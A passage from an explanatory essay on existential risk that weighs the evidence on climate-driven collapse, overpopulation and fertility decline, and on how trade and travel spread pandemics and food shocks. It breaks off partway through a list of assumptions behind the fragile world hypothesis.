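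The actuaries defend this approach by comparing it with insurance regulation. An insurer has to show that it could survive a year so bad that it is expected only once in two centuries, and the actuaries think governments should apply the same test to the planet. They also object that economists who predict small losses from warming tend to leave out tipping points, migration and war, so their low estimates partly reflect those omissions. This second point is strong, because a model that leaves out famine cannot predict the losses famine would cause.

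But an insurer calculates its 200-year loss, whereas the matrix puts a temperature and a death toll in the same row without deriving one from the other. The warming in the first row is also close to what governments are already heading for. If warming passes 1.5°C around 2030 and reaches 2.7°C in 2100, as Climate Action Tracker expects, it will be between 1.8 and 1.9°C in 2050. Two billion deaths spread over the years until then would be about 83 million a year, compared with the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes.

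*The mortality cost of carbon* (Daniel Bressler, 2021) coincidentally also projects 83 million deaths, but over the whole period to 2100, on a path to about 4°C of warming. It counts only deaths from temperature and leaves out famine, disease and war, so its total is likely too low. Still, the actuaries' first row implies about as many deaths every year, at half the warming. The causes Bressler left out would have to account for nearly all of those deaths, and *Planetary Solvency* does not show how.

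The "extreme" row is less likely because the world would have to warm about two and a half times as fast as it has recently to reach 3°C by 2050. The matrix is reasonable as a stress test of whether governments could cope, but newspapers mostly repeated it as a forecast, which the evidence does not support.

### From catastrophe to collapse

The best-known case for the third premise is *Climate Endgame* (2022), in which Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They give four reasons to suspect that it could lead to a global catastrophe or worse:

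- Climate change played a part in past mass extinctions and in the fall of many earlier societies.
- It could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics.
- Many smaller stresses could combine and make several systems fail at once.
- It could leave people unable to recover from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war.

Kemp and colleagues also map where people would live in average annual temperatures above 29°C. About 30 million people live in such heat today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. In a scenario with high emissions and fast population growth, 2 billion people would do so by 2070, many of them in fragile states and some in countries with nuclear weapons. This overlap is worrying, but a map cannot show how often heat would cause a fragile state to fail or how a nuclear power would respond.

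"Climate Endgame" defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, a higher threshold than most definitions use. The paper proposes a research agenda and does not estimate the probability of such a catastrophe.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that catastrophic climate risks "should be neither understated nor overstated". They pointed out that a large share of the literature already uses RCP8.5 and similar scenarios, which they consider implausible, and argued that the extremes, if anything, get too much attention. Kemp and colleagues answered that the risks remain neglected, plausible and safe to study. Two law professors, J. B. Ruhl and Robin Kundis Craig, added a more practical proposal that governments design scenarios for extreme warming to help them plan for it.

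Both sides in the first exchange have a point, because they are describing different gaps in the research. Thousands of papers apply a very hot scenario to a single crop or river basin, but very few examine what happens if the crop fails in the same year as a financial crisis and a border war. Burgess and colleagues are right about the first premise, and the new emissions scenarios have since moved closer to their view, but that does little to answer the question Kemp and colleagues raise about the third premise.

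*Climate change and the threat to civilization* (2022), by Daniel Steel, Tyler DesRoches and Kian Mintz-Woo, distinguishes three kinds of collapse. In a local collapse, some vulnerable countries lose the ability to keep order and supply food. In a "broken world", this happens widely, but some large cities and national governments survive. In a global collapse, no functioning state is left. Existing evidence about drought and conflict bears mainly on local collapse, but the third premise requires either a global collapse or a broken world that keeps getting worse.

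### Tracing the steps

In *Re-framing the threat of global warming* (2021), Catherine Richards, Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood tried to find out how much evidence there is for each step. They searched for studies with data on modern societies and drew the results as a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Warming damages farming and disrupts the food supply. Shortages and high prices can lead to economic shocks, political instability, hunger, migration and conflict. Some arrows lead back to an earlier step because, for example, a country at war grows less food.

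Part of the diagram happened in 2010, when a heatwave ruined much of Russia's wheat harvest, the government banned exports, and world prices rose. Several researchers think that expensive bread contributed to the uprisings in Arab countries the next year. If they are right, a single bad summer helped to bring down governments thousands of kilometres away. But people in those countries had many other reasons to revolt, and most of the world barely noticed the higher price of wheat.

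The thickness of a line in the diagram depends on how many studies Richards and colleagues found for that link, not on how strong the effect is. A thick line between food prices and unrest can therefore represent a weak effect, and multiplying the thicknesses along a chain of arrows would not give a probability of collapse. The studies also come from a world in which a country in trouble can still buy food from others, which would have to stop for collapse to be global.

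*Assessing climate change's contribution to global catastrophic risk* (S. J. Beard and colleagues, 2021) uses the critical systems and failures of prevention from Avin's classification to propose how climate change could contribute to a global catastrophe, through a "global systems death spiral". For example, if harvests fail, hungry people may clear forests and overfish the seas to make up the difference. That damages the ecosystems on which the next harvests depend and weakens the states that might have stopped the damage. Each round leaves both nature and society in worse shape, so the decline could continue even if the climate stopped changing.

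Such spirals have probably happened on a small scale. It is unclear whether one could become global, because some effects counteract them. High food prices encourage farmers elsewhere to plant more, and famine reduces emissions. Beard and colleagues set out to build a framework for assessment and do not estimate how likely a spiral is. They acknowledge that nobody can currently verify the claim that climate change is an imminent threat to humanity. Several of these studies share authors (Kemp worked on both this paper and *Climate Endgame*), so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

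### The case that people would survive

John Halstead's book-length report *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) makes the most detailed case against the third premise. Halstead built several models of the risk that climate change directly causes human extinction, and he struggled to get that risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. He considers indirect effects, especially war between great powers, a bigger worry than heat or hunger.

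Much of his case rests on geography and the distant past. Extreme heat would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, and land that is now too cold would become easier to farm. Mammals did well in periods when the Earth was far hotter than it is likely to become in the next few centuries. Ord similarly argues in *The Precipice* that even 20°C of warming would leave many coastal and some upland areas free of lethal heat. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 comes mostly from things that nobody has thought of.

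This is a persuasive argument against extinction but a weaker one against collapse, since a planet on which mammals thrive may still be a poor place for 8 billion people who depend on a few staple crops. Today's warming is also much faster than most past warming, and the fastest known episodes include some of the mass extinctions that Kemp and colleagues cite.

William MacAskill extends the argument to farming in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), writing that even with 15°C of warming, the heat would not pass the lethal limits for crops in most regions. The table's 6.6°C plus the warming from losing the low clouds would come to about that much. Émile Torres, a critic of this school of thought, asked several climate scientists and other experts about the claim for an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and they sharply disagreed with it. A crop can survive a temperature and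 still yield little, and it also needs water, pollinators and somebody able to work outdoors. MacAskill may be right that farming would continue somewhere at 15°C, but there is hardly any research on how many people it could feed.

### Would the loss be permanent?

Climate Action Tracker warns that the world is heading for an "irrecoverable overshoot", meaning that warming would pass 1.5°C and not fall back below it this century. Such warming would be very hard to undo. Even on the mildest path still open, returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> from the air, and UNEP is unsure that anyone can do it. Getting from 1,300 ppm to the 300 ppm at which the low clouds formed again would require removing about 7,800 billion tonnes, roughly 24 times as much, before counting the CO<sub>2</sub> the oceans would release.

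The fourth premise, however, concerns people, who might rebuild on a hotter planet. The evidence on recovery is fairly encouraging, but it comes from societies that rebuilt in a mild and stable climate. Unlike most disasters, climate change would still be a hazard during the recovery, which is why Rodriguez became somewhat more worried about permanent stagnation. If the third premise is true, the fourth is therefore stronger for climate change than for most other threats.

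### Where the estimates part

The premise that matters most is that a climate catastrophe would lead to a permanent loss, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose everyone accepts a 5% chance of extreme warming and a 50% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity. The probability of both is then 2.5%. To reach Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that such a catastrophe leads to a permanent loss has to be 4%, while Halstead's 1 in 100,000 requires a chance of 0.04%.

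No plausible disagreement about the climate could produce this hundredfold difference, because doubling the chance of extreme warming would only double the estimated risk. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Halstead's figure covers only extinction while Ord's also includes unrecoverable collapse. The rest comes from disagreement about the third premise and about how much weight to give to causes that nobody can yet describe.

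Kemp and colleagues would probably reject how the calculation is set up. They think climate change could become catastrophic even at modest levels of warming if it struck societies that were already fragile. In their view the 5% is irrelevant, because the danger would begin at temperatures that current policies make likely. The argument then depends even more on the third premise, since 2 or 3°C of warming could end civilisation only through the wars, famines and failures of government that followed. Climate models cannot predict how people would behave in those conditions, and the Russian wheat harvest of 2010 is about the closest evidence available.

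## Is overpopulation an existential risk?

A place is overpopulated when more people live there than its environment can support, given how much they consume and what technology they have. Ecologists call the number an environment can support indefinitely its carrying capacity, a term they mostly use for animals. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, which had plenty of lichen and no predators. By 1963 there were about 6,000 reindeer. They had eaten most of the lichen, which grows back very slowly, and after one hard winter the biologist David Klein found only 42 alive. The herd later died out.

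A population can overshoot its carrying capacity for a while by using up the resources it lives on, but this lowers the capacity for the survivors. Overpopulation could be existential for humanity if something similar happened worldwide and the damage lasted.

For people, though, carrying capacity has no single value. A crude formula shows why:

*carrying capacity = yearly supply ÷ yearly use per person*

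People can change both how much is available and how much they use. Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that the world's farms could feed about 4 billion more people if all their crops were eaten directly by people instead of going to animal feed and fuel. The biologist Joel Cohen collected dozens of estimates in *How Many People Can the Earth Support?* (1995). One of the oldest, from 1679, is by the Dutch microscope maker Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who got 13.4 billion by scaling up the population density of Holland. The rest range from under 1 billion to over 1,000 billion, partly because the estimators were answering different questions. For example, keeping people alive on grain takes much less land than providing them with meat and cars while preserving some forest for wildlife.

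Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* reports that experts think the Earth could feed 10.3 billion people under ideal conditions but not under present ones. The demographer Frank Swiaczny says in the article that the limit depends mainly on how people produce and consume.

### Malthus's premises

Malthus's argument of 1798 has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People need food, and they will always want sex about as much as they do now.
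2. An unchecked population doubles roughly every 25 years, as it was then doing in the United States.
3. Food production can grow by at most a fixed amount in each 25 years.
4. Therefore something must keep the population down to what the food supply allows, and that something is misery or vice.

In the second edition he added a gentler check, which was for people to marry late and abstain until then.

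Malthus calculated that after 225 years the population would have grown 512-fold and the food supply only tenfold. In the roughly 225 years since, world population has grown from about 1 billion to 8.2 billion, and food production has grown somewhat more, since people now eat better on average. He was therefore about right on food but wrong about births, which fell without hunger forcing them down. In a draft handbook chapter, the economist Vogl lists explanations that scholars have debated for this decline, including falling child mortality, the spread of new attitudes, social and economic change, and access to contraception.

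The logic still holds for any population that keeps growing exponentially on a finite planet. But this one seems to be about to stop.

### What happened after *The Population Bomb*

Paul Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, in countries including Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia. The worst famine of the century, in China between 1959 and 1961, killed tens of millions, mainly because of the government's farming policies.

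Ehrlich was especially pessimistic about India, where farmers were just starting to plant new high-yielding wheat. Their wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Worldwide, the food supply per person has grown from about 2,200 calories a day in the early 1960s to nearly 3,000.

Norman Borlaug, who bred that wheat, said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the new crops had given people a breathing space of perhaps three decades, which they would waste unless they also slowed population growth. They did slow it, by having fewer children. Women had about five each in the late 1960s, and IISD's *Global population to peak this century* gives averages of 3.3 for 1990 and 2.3 for 2024. Ehrlich was badly wrong about the 1970s, but that doesn't show that growth at the 1960s rate would have been harmless.

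Ehrlich's bet with the economist Julian Simon is weaker evidence than people usually suppose. In 1980, Ehrlich bet that the prices of five metals would rise over ten years, after inflation. They fell, and he paid Simon. But according to a later check, Ehrlich would have won in most decades since 1900.

### *The Limits to Growth* and the data

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a more careful argument than Ehrlich's. It used a computer model called World3, which links population, industry, food, resources and pollution through feedback loops, and ran it under different assumptions. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, points out that the report did not predict that resources would run out by 1990, although critics have claimed for decades that it did.

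Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model with data on ten variables. The last column shows how often each scenario fitted best, with ties counted for every scenario involved. For two variables, none of the four fitted well enough.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Result in the model | Best fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past trends continue | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
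| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline, but no collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, smaller families and a deliberate limit on industry | No serious decline | 3 |

Herrington concludes that growth will probably halt within a decade or so, but that the data cannot show whether a collapse would follow. Newspapers nevertheless reported the findings as confirmation that collapse was coming. The two best-fitting scenarios hardly differ before 2020, so almost any data from before then would fit both. All four scenarios also put food per person 10 to 15% below the actual level, an error that matters because people use the model to predict hunger.

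Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to match the past 50 years. Their version collapses between 2024 and 2030 because resources run out. The overall error fell by 18%, but the error for human welfare doubled, and one fitted value implies a labour force larger than the entire working-age population. They warn against relying on the timing, and say the equations hold only up to the peak because societies would reorganise during a collapse. The model therefore can't show how steep the fall would be.

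Economists objected from the start that World3 has no prices. When copper gets scarce it gets expensive, so people mine poorer ore, recycle more or use aluminium instead. Herrington replies that prices still leave out most of the social cost of pollution and depletion, and that governments heavily subsidise fossil fuels. This reply is good for pollution, since nobody has to pay to use the air, but weak for metals, which people buy and sell. The economist William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that the model was measurement without data. The recalibration only partly answers him, because resources and pollution, which cause collapse in the model, are also the hardest to compare with real figures.

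Even in the worst runs, billions of people are still alive when the simulations end in 2100. Such a collapse would be one of the worst disasters in history, but World3 does not show whether people would recover from it.

### People, affluence and technology

In the early 1970s Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren popularised a way of separating the effect of numbers from everything else:

*impact = population × affluence × technology*

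Affluence is consumption per person, and technology is damage per unit of consumption. For CO<sub>2</sub>, the three factors are the number of people, income per person and emissions per dollar of income. The equation is true by definition, because the units cancel.

If world population grows from 8.2 to 10.3 billion and nothing else changes, impact grows by a factor of 10.3 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.26. That is an increase of about a quarter. But emissions per head vary far more than that. On figures from the Global Carbon Project, an American emits about 14 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> a year from fossil fuels, the average person 4.7 and a Nigerian about 0.6. The effect of the extra 2.1 billion people therefore depends on how they live:

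| If the extra people emit as much as | Increase in world emissions |
|---|---|
| Nigerians do now | 3% |
| the average person does now | 26% |
| Americans do now | 76% |

Most of the growth will be in sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Asia, so the first row is more accurate initially. But it assumes that these people stay poor, which would be a bad outcome to hope for. According to Swiaczny, the richest tenth of humanity accounts for about half of all resource use, and the poorest half for less than a tenth.

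The three factors also affect each other. Families with fewer children often have more to spend on each child, which raises affluence, and a larger population may include more people who invent cleaner technology. Multiplying by 1.26 therefore gives only a first approximation.

### When growth will stop

The 10.3 billion figure comes from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which gives an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century. A decade earlier, the UN put that chance at about 30%. As of October 2026, the UN Population Division lists the 2024 edition as its latest.

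| Forecast | Peak population | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2019 | None by 2100 (10.9 billion and rising) | – |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, 2020 | 9.7 billion | 2064 |
| United Nations, 2022 | 10.4 billion | 2086 |
| United Nations, 2024 | just under 10.3 billion | 2084 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | about 9 billion | about 2056 |

The United Nations figures in the table come from Voronoi, a data graphics site. The newest forecast, by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, concludes that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population steady in the long run. They found fertility falling in 219 of 236 countries, with no sign of levelling off in any of them, according to an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*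 (2026). Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that 37 countries recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

Their peak is close to the UN's own low variant of 2022, which Capital Group's *How population decline could upend the global economy* gives as 8.9 billion in 2053. The claim about replacement depends on a small difference. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the world's replacement rate at about 2.20, because many girls in poor countries still die young, and estimates of actual fertility are between 2.2 and 2.3. Birth records in many poor countries aren't good enough to measure a difference that small, and Fernández-Villaverde himself concedes that the data can be fragile, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic winter is coming*. Still, the UN has lowered its projected peak twice and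 may have to do so again, given the new birth counts.

### The fear of too few people

Some economists now think a shrinking population is a greater long-run danger than overpopulation. Ageing is the more immediate problem, since fewer workers have to support more pensioners, but that is a problem of tax, retirement and care policy. The existential concern is what would happen if the population never stopped shrinking.

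Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from models in which living standards rise because people discover new ideas. In a simplified case, each person contributes ideas at a steady rate and the population shrinks by 1% a year. From then on, people would live only as many years in total as a stable population of the starting size would live in a century. The stock of ideas therefore approaches a limit, and living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero. Jones also finds that a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate can get stuck on this path.

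Geruso and Spears (2023) add that a shock that a large population would survive might wipe out a small one. They forecast that the population would become small without a plague, after a few centuries of the birth rates that most of humanity already has. Their book *After the Spike* (2025) argues that people should aim to stabilise the population, without forcing anyone to have children.

The decline would be fast by historical standards but slow compared with most dangers on lists of existential risks. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. With 30 years to a generation, a population of 10 billion would fall to about 350 million after three centuries. It would take about a thousand years to reach 80,000, the upper end of the range in which Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not. Birth rates would have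 to stay low everywhere throughout, including among religious groups that now have six or seven children per family.

Nobody has yet found a reliable way to raise fertility. Singapore has set aside nearly 7 billion Singapore dollars for marriage and parenthood incentives in 2026, and Aris reports that its fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025. But a few decades of failed subsidies are weak evidence about the next thousand years. Forty years ago, hardly anyone expected Tokyo to have higher fertility than Mexico City, but Thompson writes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that it now does.

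Elon Musk has called population collapse a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming. Weil (2023), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, quotes him but does not share his alarm. A 2014 study of 40 countries by Ronald Lee, Andrew Mason and colleagues found that fertility somewhat below replacement gives the highest consumption per person, because a workforce that isn't growing needs less new equipment. This result concerns moderate decline, so it doesn't refute Jones. A stronger reply to Jones is that AI may also come to produce ideas, probably long before the population has shrunk very far.

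### The case that numbers still count

In *Underestimating the Challenges of Avoiding a Ghastly Future* (2021), Corey Bradshaw and colleagues, including Paul and Anne Ehrlich, argue that most people fail to grasp how much damage humanity is doing to the systems it depends on. They link population growth to soil loss, extinctions, pollution, hunger and conflict. Their main measure of overshoot is the ecological footprint, by which people used 73% of what the Earth could regenerate in 1960 and about 170% in 2016.

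Population grew about two and a half times over the same period, slightly more than the footprint did. In the identity, rising affluence and better technology roughly cancelled out, so population growth accounts for the whole increase in the footprint. This supports Bradshaw's side more than the comparison of emissions per head would suggest, because that comparison concerns future growth, which will be slower and mostly among the poor.

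The footprint is largely another way of measuring climate change. About 60% of it is CO<sub>2</sub>, which its designers convert into the area of forest needed to absorb the gas. Without that part, the 2016 figure drops to about 68%, and there is no overshoot. Linus Blomqvist and colleagues made this objection in 2013. The footprint hardly reflects eroded soil or emptied aquifers, which are closer to the reindeer's lichen.

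Cutting births would also work too slowly to prevent most of this damage. Bradshaw and Barry Brook calculated in 2014 that even a rapid switch to one child per woman everywhere would leave about as many people in 2100 as there were in 2014. In 2025, Mark Budolfson and colleagues, including Geruso and Spears, compared a shrinking population with one that keeps growing for two centuries. The two scenarios differ by billions of people in 2200 but by less than a tenth of a degree in temperature, because the study assumes that each person will emit much less by the time the populations diverge.

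### What population control did

The record of population control is another reason for caution. In the first edition of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich suggested that the United States should have helped India sterilise every man with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause". During the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, Indian officials sterilised about 8 million people in one year. Many were poor men whom officials had threatened with losing their jobs, rations or housing. China's one-child policy lasted from about 1980 to 2015 and involved forced abortions and sterilisations on an enormous scale.

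It is doubtful how much of this coercion was necessary even for lowering fertility. Chinese fertility had already fallen from almost six children per woman in 1970 to under three by the time the one-child policy began. The earlier campaign was also coercive, though less so. But Thailand and South Korea reached very low fertility without anything comparable to the one-child policy.

In 1994 governments meeting in Cairo affirmed that couples and individuals have a right to decide freely how many children to have, and to have the means to do so. Bradshaw and colleagues accept this right and want to lower fertility only through policies that respect human rights. Girls' schooling and free contraception would be worth paying for even if the world's population were much smaller.

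### Hazard, exposure or multiplier

Population mostly multiplies the effect each person has on the soil, the air and fisheries. It also partly determines exposure, since a flood affects more people when more live on the flood plain. It is not itself a hazard, because it does no damage on its own. Rapid growth can also make countries more vulnerable. The UN's 2022 revision, as summarised by IISD, describes such growth as "both a cause and a consequence of slow progress in development", partly because educating ever more children leaves less money for other spending.

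Ord's formula for risk factors subtracts the risk when a factor is at its minimum. This does not work for population, because the minimum is zero, which is extinction. It makes more sense to compare 10.3 billion people with today's 8.2 billion. Ord estimates the direct risk from climate change and other environmental damage at about 0.2% combined this century. If that risk were proportional to population, the extra people would account for about a fifth of it, or 0.04 percentage points. The actual share could be larger if damage accelerates past some threshold, or close to zero if most of the extra people consume as little as the poorer half of humanity does today.

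## How worldwide trade and travel spread and amplify disasters

Population growth exposes more people to disasters, and trade and travel spread those disasters farther. World trade in goods grew about twelvefold in value between 1980 and 2022, unadjusted for inflation, and the number of air passengers grew about sevenfold between 1980 and 2019. A crop failure or a new virus can now affect people on the other side of the world within weeks. But trade and travel also bring people food and medicine, so more of them could either raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe.

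### How a local failure spreads

The tsunami that hit Japan in March 2011 shut down a factory that made a pigment for metallic car paint. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* describes how this surprised carmakers, who had tried to protect themselves by buying from several paint suppliers. All of those suppliers got the pigment from this one factory, and Ford had to stop taking orders for cars in some shades of black and red.

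Systemic risk usually develops when a local failure spreads through commercial links to firms that may never have heard of the place where it started. Concentrated supply then increases the damage, because many buyers unknowingly depend on the same source. Research that Manheim cites found that 12 to 13% of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the chain.

How quickly people recover depends on the stocks, spare capacity and substitutes they can use until someone repairs the fault. Car buyers could choose a white car instead, but city dwellers have much less to fall back on when food or electricity stops arriving. In *On the Future* (2018), Martin Rees warns that cities without power would become uninhabitable within days.

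When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, other banks had too little capital to absorb losses and did not know who would fail next, so they stopped lending to each other. Central banks ended the panic by lending on an enormous scale, which they could do because they can create money. A worldwide harvest failure would be harder to relieve because nobody can create grain in the same way.

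A government can also cause such a failure on purpose. *Hosting is not capturing* (Bartha, 2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, notes that whoever controls a chokepoint in a network can threaten to cut others off, as Russia did with gas. Buying from several countries reduces this danger but usually costs more.

### Effective distance

Diseases spread along travel routes, and researchers can measure how closely these connect two places. In 2013 the physicists Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing proposed using an "effective distance" instead of kilometres:

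*effective distance = 1 − ln P*

Here *P* is the share of travellers leaving one place who go to another, and ln is the natural logarithm. A 10% share gives a distance of 3.3, and a 0.1% share gives 7.9. Each tenfold reduction in the share adds 2.3 to the distance.

The distance of a route with several legs is the sum of the distances of its legs, and the shortest route is the one used. Two legs through a hub, each taken by 10% of travellers, add up to 6.6, which is shorter than a direct flight that only 0.1% of travellers take. An infection is therefore more likely to arrive through the hub.

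Effective distance also depends on direction. Suppose half of the travellers leaving a small island go to one big city, but only 0.1% of travellers leaving the city go to the island. The effective distance is then 1.7 from the island to the city, but 7.9 from the city to the island.

On an ordinary map, a modern epidemic seems to jump around at random. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) explains that it spreads as a regular wave on a map that shows each place's effective distance from the outbreak's origin. Anyone who knows the wave's speed can then calculate when the disease will reach a given place. Without the speed, they can still work out the order in which any disease will reach different places.

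*Networked Infectiousness* (2025) simulates an epidemic that starts in Beirut and takes about 400 days to reach the most remote places, at an effective distance of about 11.4. That is one unit every 35 days. At the same speed, the disease would arrive at these times:

| Share of travellers from the source | Effective distance | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2 months |
| 10% | 3.3 | 4 months |
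| 1% | 5.6 | 6 to 7 months |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 9 months |

Brockmann and Helbing tested the measure on the 2003 SARS outbreak and the 2009 influenza pandemic, and it predicted when countries would report their first cases much better than geographical distance did. *Hyperbolic Mapping of Human Proximity Networks* (2020) finds a similar pattern in simulated epidemics among people who meet face to face, using a different measure of distance. Brockmann and Helbing's original measure considers only the most likely route to each place. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) extends it to cover all routes, and the extended measure also matches arrival times in simulations of the American airport network.

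The measure works less well for things that spread only after repeated exposure. One infected passenger can start an epidemic, but a bank may survive the failure of one partner and collapse after the third. *Topological data analysis of contagion maps for examining spreading processes on networks* (2014) shows that how such failures spread depends heavily on how many each member of the network can withstand. A map of flights or shipping routes is therefore not enough to predict a financial crisis.

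### What COVID-19 added

The early spread of COVID-19 largely matched the measure. Bangkok was the top foreign destination for air travellers from Wuhan, and in January 2020 Thailand became the first country outside China to confirm a case. But early arrival did not mean a severe epidemic. Thailand recorded about 60 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, while Italy, which confirmed its first cases more than two weeks after Thailand, recorded over 70,000.

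The pandemic also showed how briefly travel restrictions can delay an outbreak. If a government cuts arrivals by 90%, as many infected passengers will arrive as before once the epidemic abroad is ten times larger. That takes 3.3 doublings, or about 10 days if cases double every three days. Cutting arrivals by 99% extends the delay to only about 20 days. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in 2020 that closing off Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by three to five days, because infected people had already left. It had more effect abroad, where it reduced imported cases by nearly 80% for a few weeks.

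COVID-19 reached nearly every country and a Chilean base in Antarctica. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2% of humanity. That passes the 10-million-death threshold for a global catastrophe but is about a fiftieth of the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold, which is 10% of humanity. The 1918 influenza killed a much larger share of the world's population, though it spread by ship and rail rather than by passenger jet. Fast travel leaves less time to prepare, but the death toll depends at least as much on the disease and on how well people can treat it.

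Trade and travel also proved fairly separable in 2020, when international tourist arrivals fell by more than 70% but the volume of trade in goods fell by only about 5%. Food was still traded, but many people lost the income to buy it. *Spatiotemporal characteristics of agricultural food import shocks* (2023) notes that the undernourished share of the world's population rose from 8.4% to 9.9% in one year, an increase of more than 100 million people.

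### Food trade in a bad year

Local harvests fail often, but the world's total harvest is much steadier. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026), in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, examined crop data from 1961 to 2023 and found that a typical country's worst year was about 30% below normal, mostly because of drought. A worldwide fall of more than 5% was rare. So in most years, some countries have grain to sell to those that need it.

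Trade helps because good harvests in some countries offset bad ones in others. Suppose 25 countries have equally large harvests that typically vary by 10% a year, independently of each other. If they share their food, the total typically varies by only 2% (10% divided by the square root of 25). The benefit shrinks if the same weather hits many countries at once, and disappears if all 25 harvests fail together.

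The supply of food on the world market also shrinks if exporters stop selling. Governments restrict exports to protect their own consumers, but when several do so, they make the shortage worse. In 2007 and 2008, India and Vietnam restricted rice exports, importers rushed to buy what was left, and the world price roughly tripled, although there had been no major harvest failure. *International crop trade networks* (2019) studied trade in maize, rice, soy and wheat among 176 countries over 21 years and found that rice was especially prone to such chains of restrictions.

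The United States and Brazil together supply over 70% of the world's soybean exports, according to *Identifying the community structure of the international food-trade multi network* (2017), and China buys 56% of the imports. Poor harvests in the United States and Brazil in the same year would leave buyers with few other suppliers.

### Food trade after a global catastrophe

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modelled much larger shocks, using a network built from 2022 trade data for wheat, maize, soy and rice, which supply about 60% of the world's calories. When a country's harvest falls by 30% in the model, all its exports fall by 30% too.

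One study compared two disasters that would reduce wheat yields by a similar amount in the typical country. In one, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan puts 37 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight and cools the land by up to 8°C. In the other, an event such as a solar storm or a worldwide cyberattack disables electricity grids and industry, so farmers run out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides.

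| | Loss of sunlight | Loss of industry |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in food imports, most countries | 50–100% | 25–50% |
| Exporters hit hardest | Those at high latitudes, such as Canada, Russia and the United States | Those that use the most fertiliser and fuel |
| Effect on trading partnerships | Nearly half of all countries see some change in their wheat partners | Most keep their wheat partners |

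The loss of sunlight is more disruptive because cold does the most damage at high latitudes, where many of the main exporters are. Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left, and if it stopped selling, the world wheat trade would practically end. Losing India and Pakistan as trading partners would make little further difference. A war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes of soot would almost completely stop most countries' food imports.

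Jehn and colleagues also removed countries from the network one by one. Removing them at random weakened the network slowly, but when they removed the biggest exporters first, it collapsed after losing 10 to 20% of countries.

These results are probably too optimistic in one way, since the model leaves out export bans, which governments would surely impose. It also leaves out damage to transport in the industrial scenario, which might make that scenario the worse of the two. But it also excludes ways countries could limit their losses, by finding new suppliers, planting hardier crops or turning to other foods such as seaweed. The results cover only trade, so they do not include estimates of how many people would starve. A country that normally imports a fifth of its grain and loses 60% of those imports loses 12% of its supply, before any damage to its own crops.

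The soot destroys the harvests, and trade passes part of the loss on to importers, so trade does not cause all of this harm. If governments had banned the food trade beforehand, importers would have lost all their imports even without a war. They might by then have grown more food at home or had fewer people to feed, although Singapore could never have grown its own wheat.

Severe climate change has a small effect in the same model. With about 5°C of warming over land by 2100, almost all countries can import more than they do now, because the main exporters are mostly far from the equator. This is more reassuring than Tigchelaar's results for maize, which concern single bad years.

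### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He offers this as an addition to the "vulnerable world hypothesis", Bostrom's idea that some future invention may destroy civilisation by default. In Manheim's version, many useful inventions can together destroy civilisation even if none is dangerous on its own.

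Suppose a system needs all of its *N* parts, which fail independently with probabilities *F<sub>1</sub>* to *F<sub>N</sub>*. The chance that the system fails has the same form as the formula for state risks:

*1 − (1 − F<sub>1</sub>)(1 − F<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − F<sub>N</sub>)*

If a system needs every part to work and each part has a 1% chance of failing, the system has about a 10% chance of failing with 10 parts and a 63% chance with 100. Giving each of the 100 parts a spare reduces that chance to about 1%, but only if the spares are independent, and the carmakers' backups were not.

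Manheim makes three assumptions and says that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

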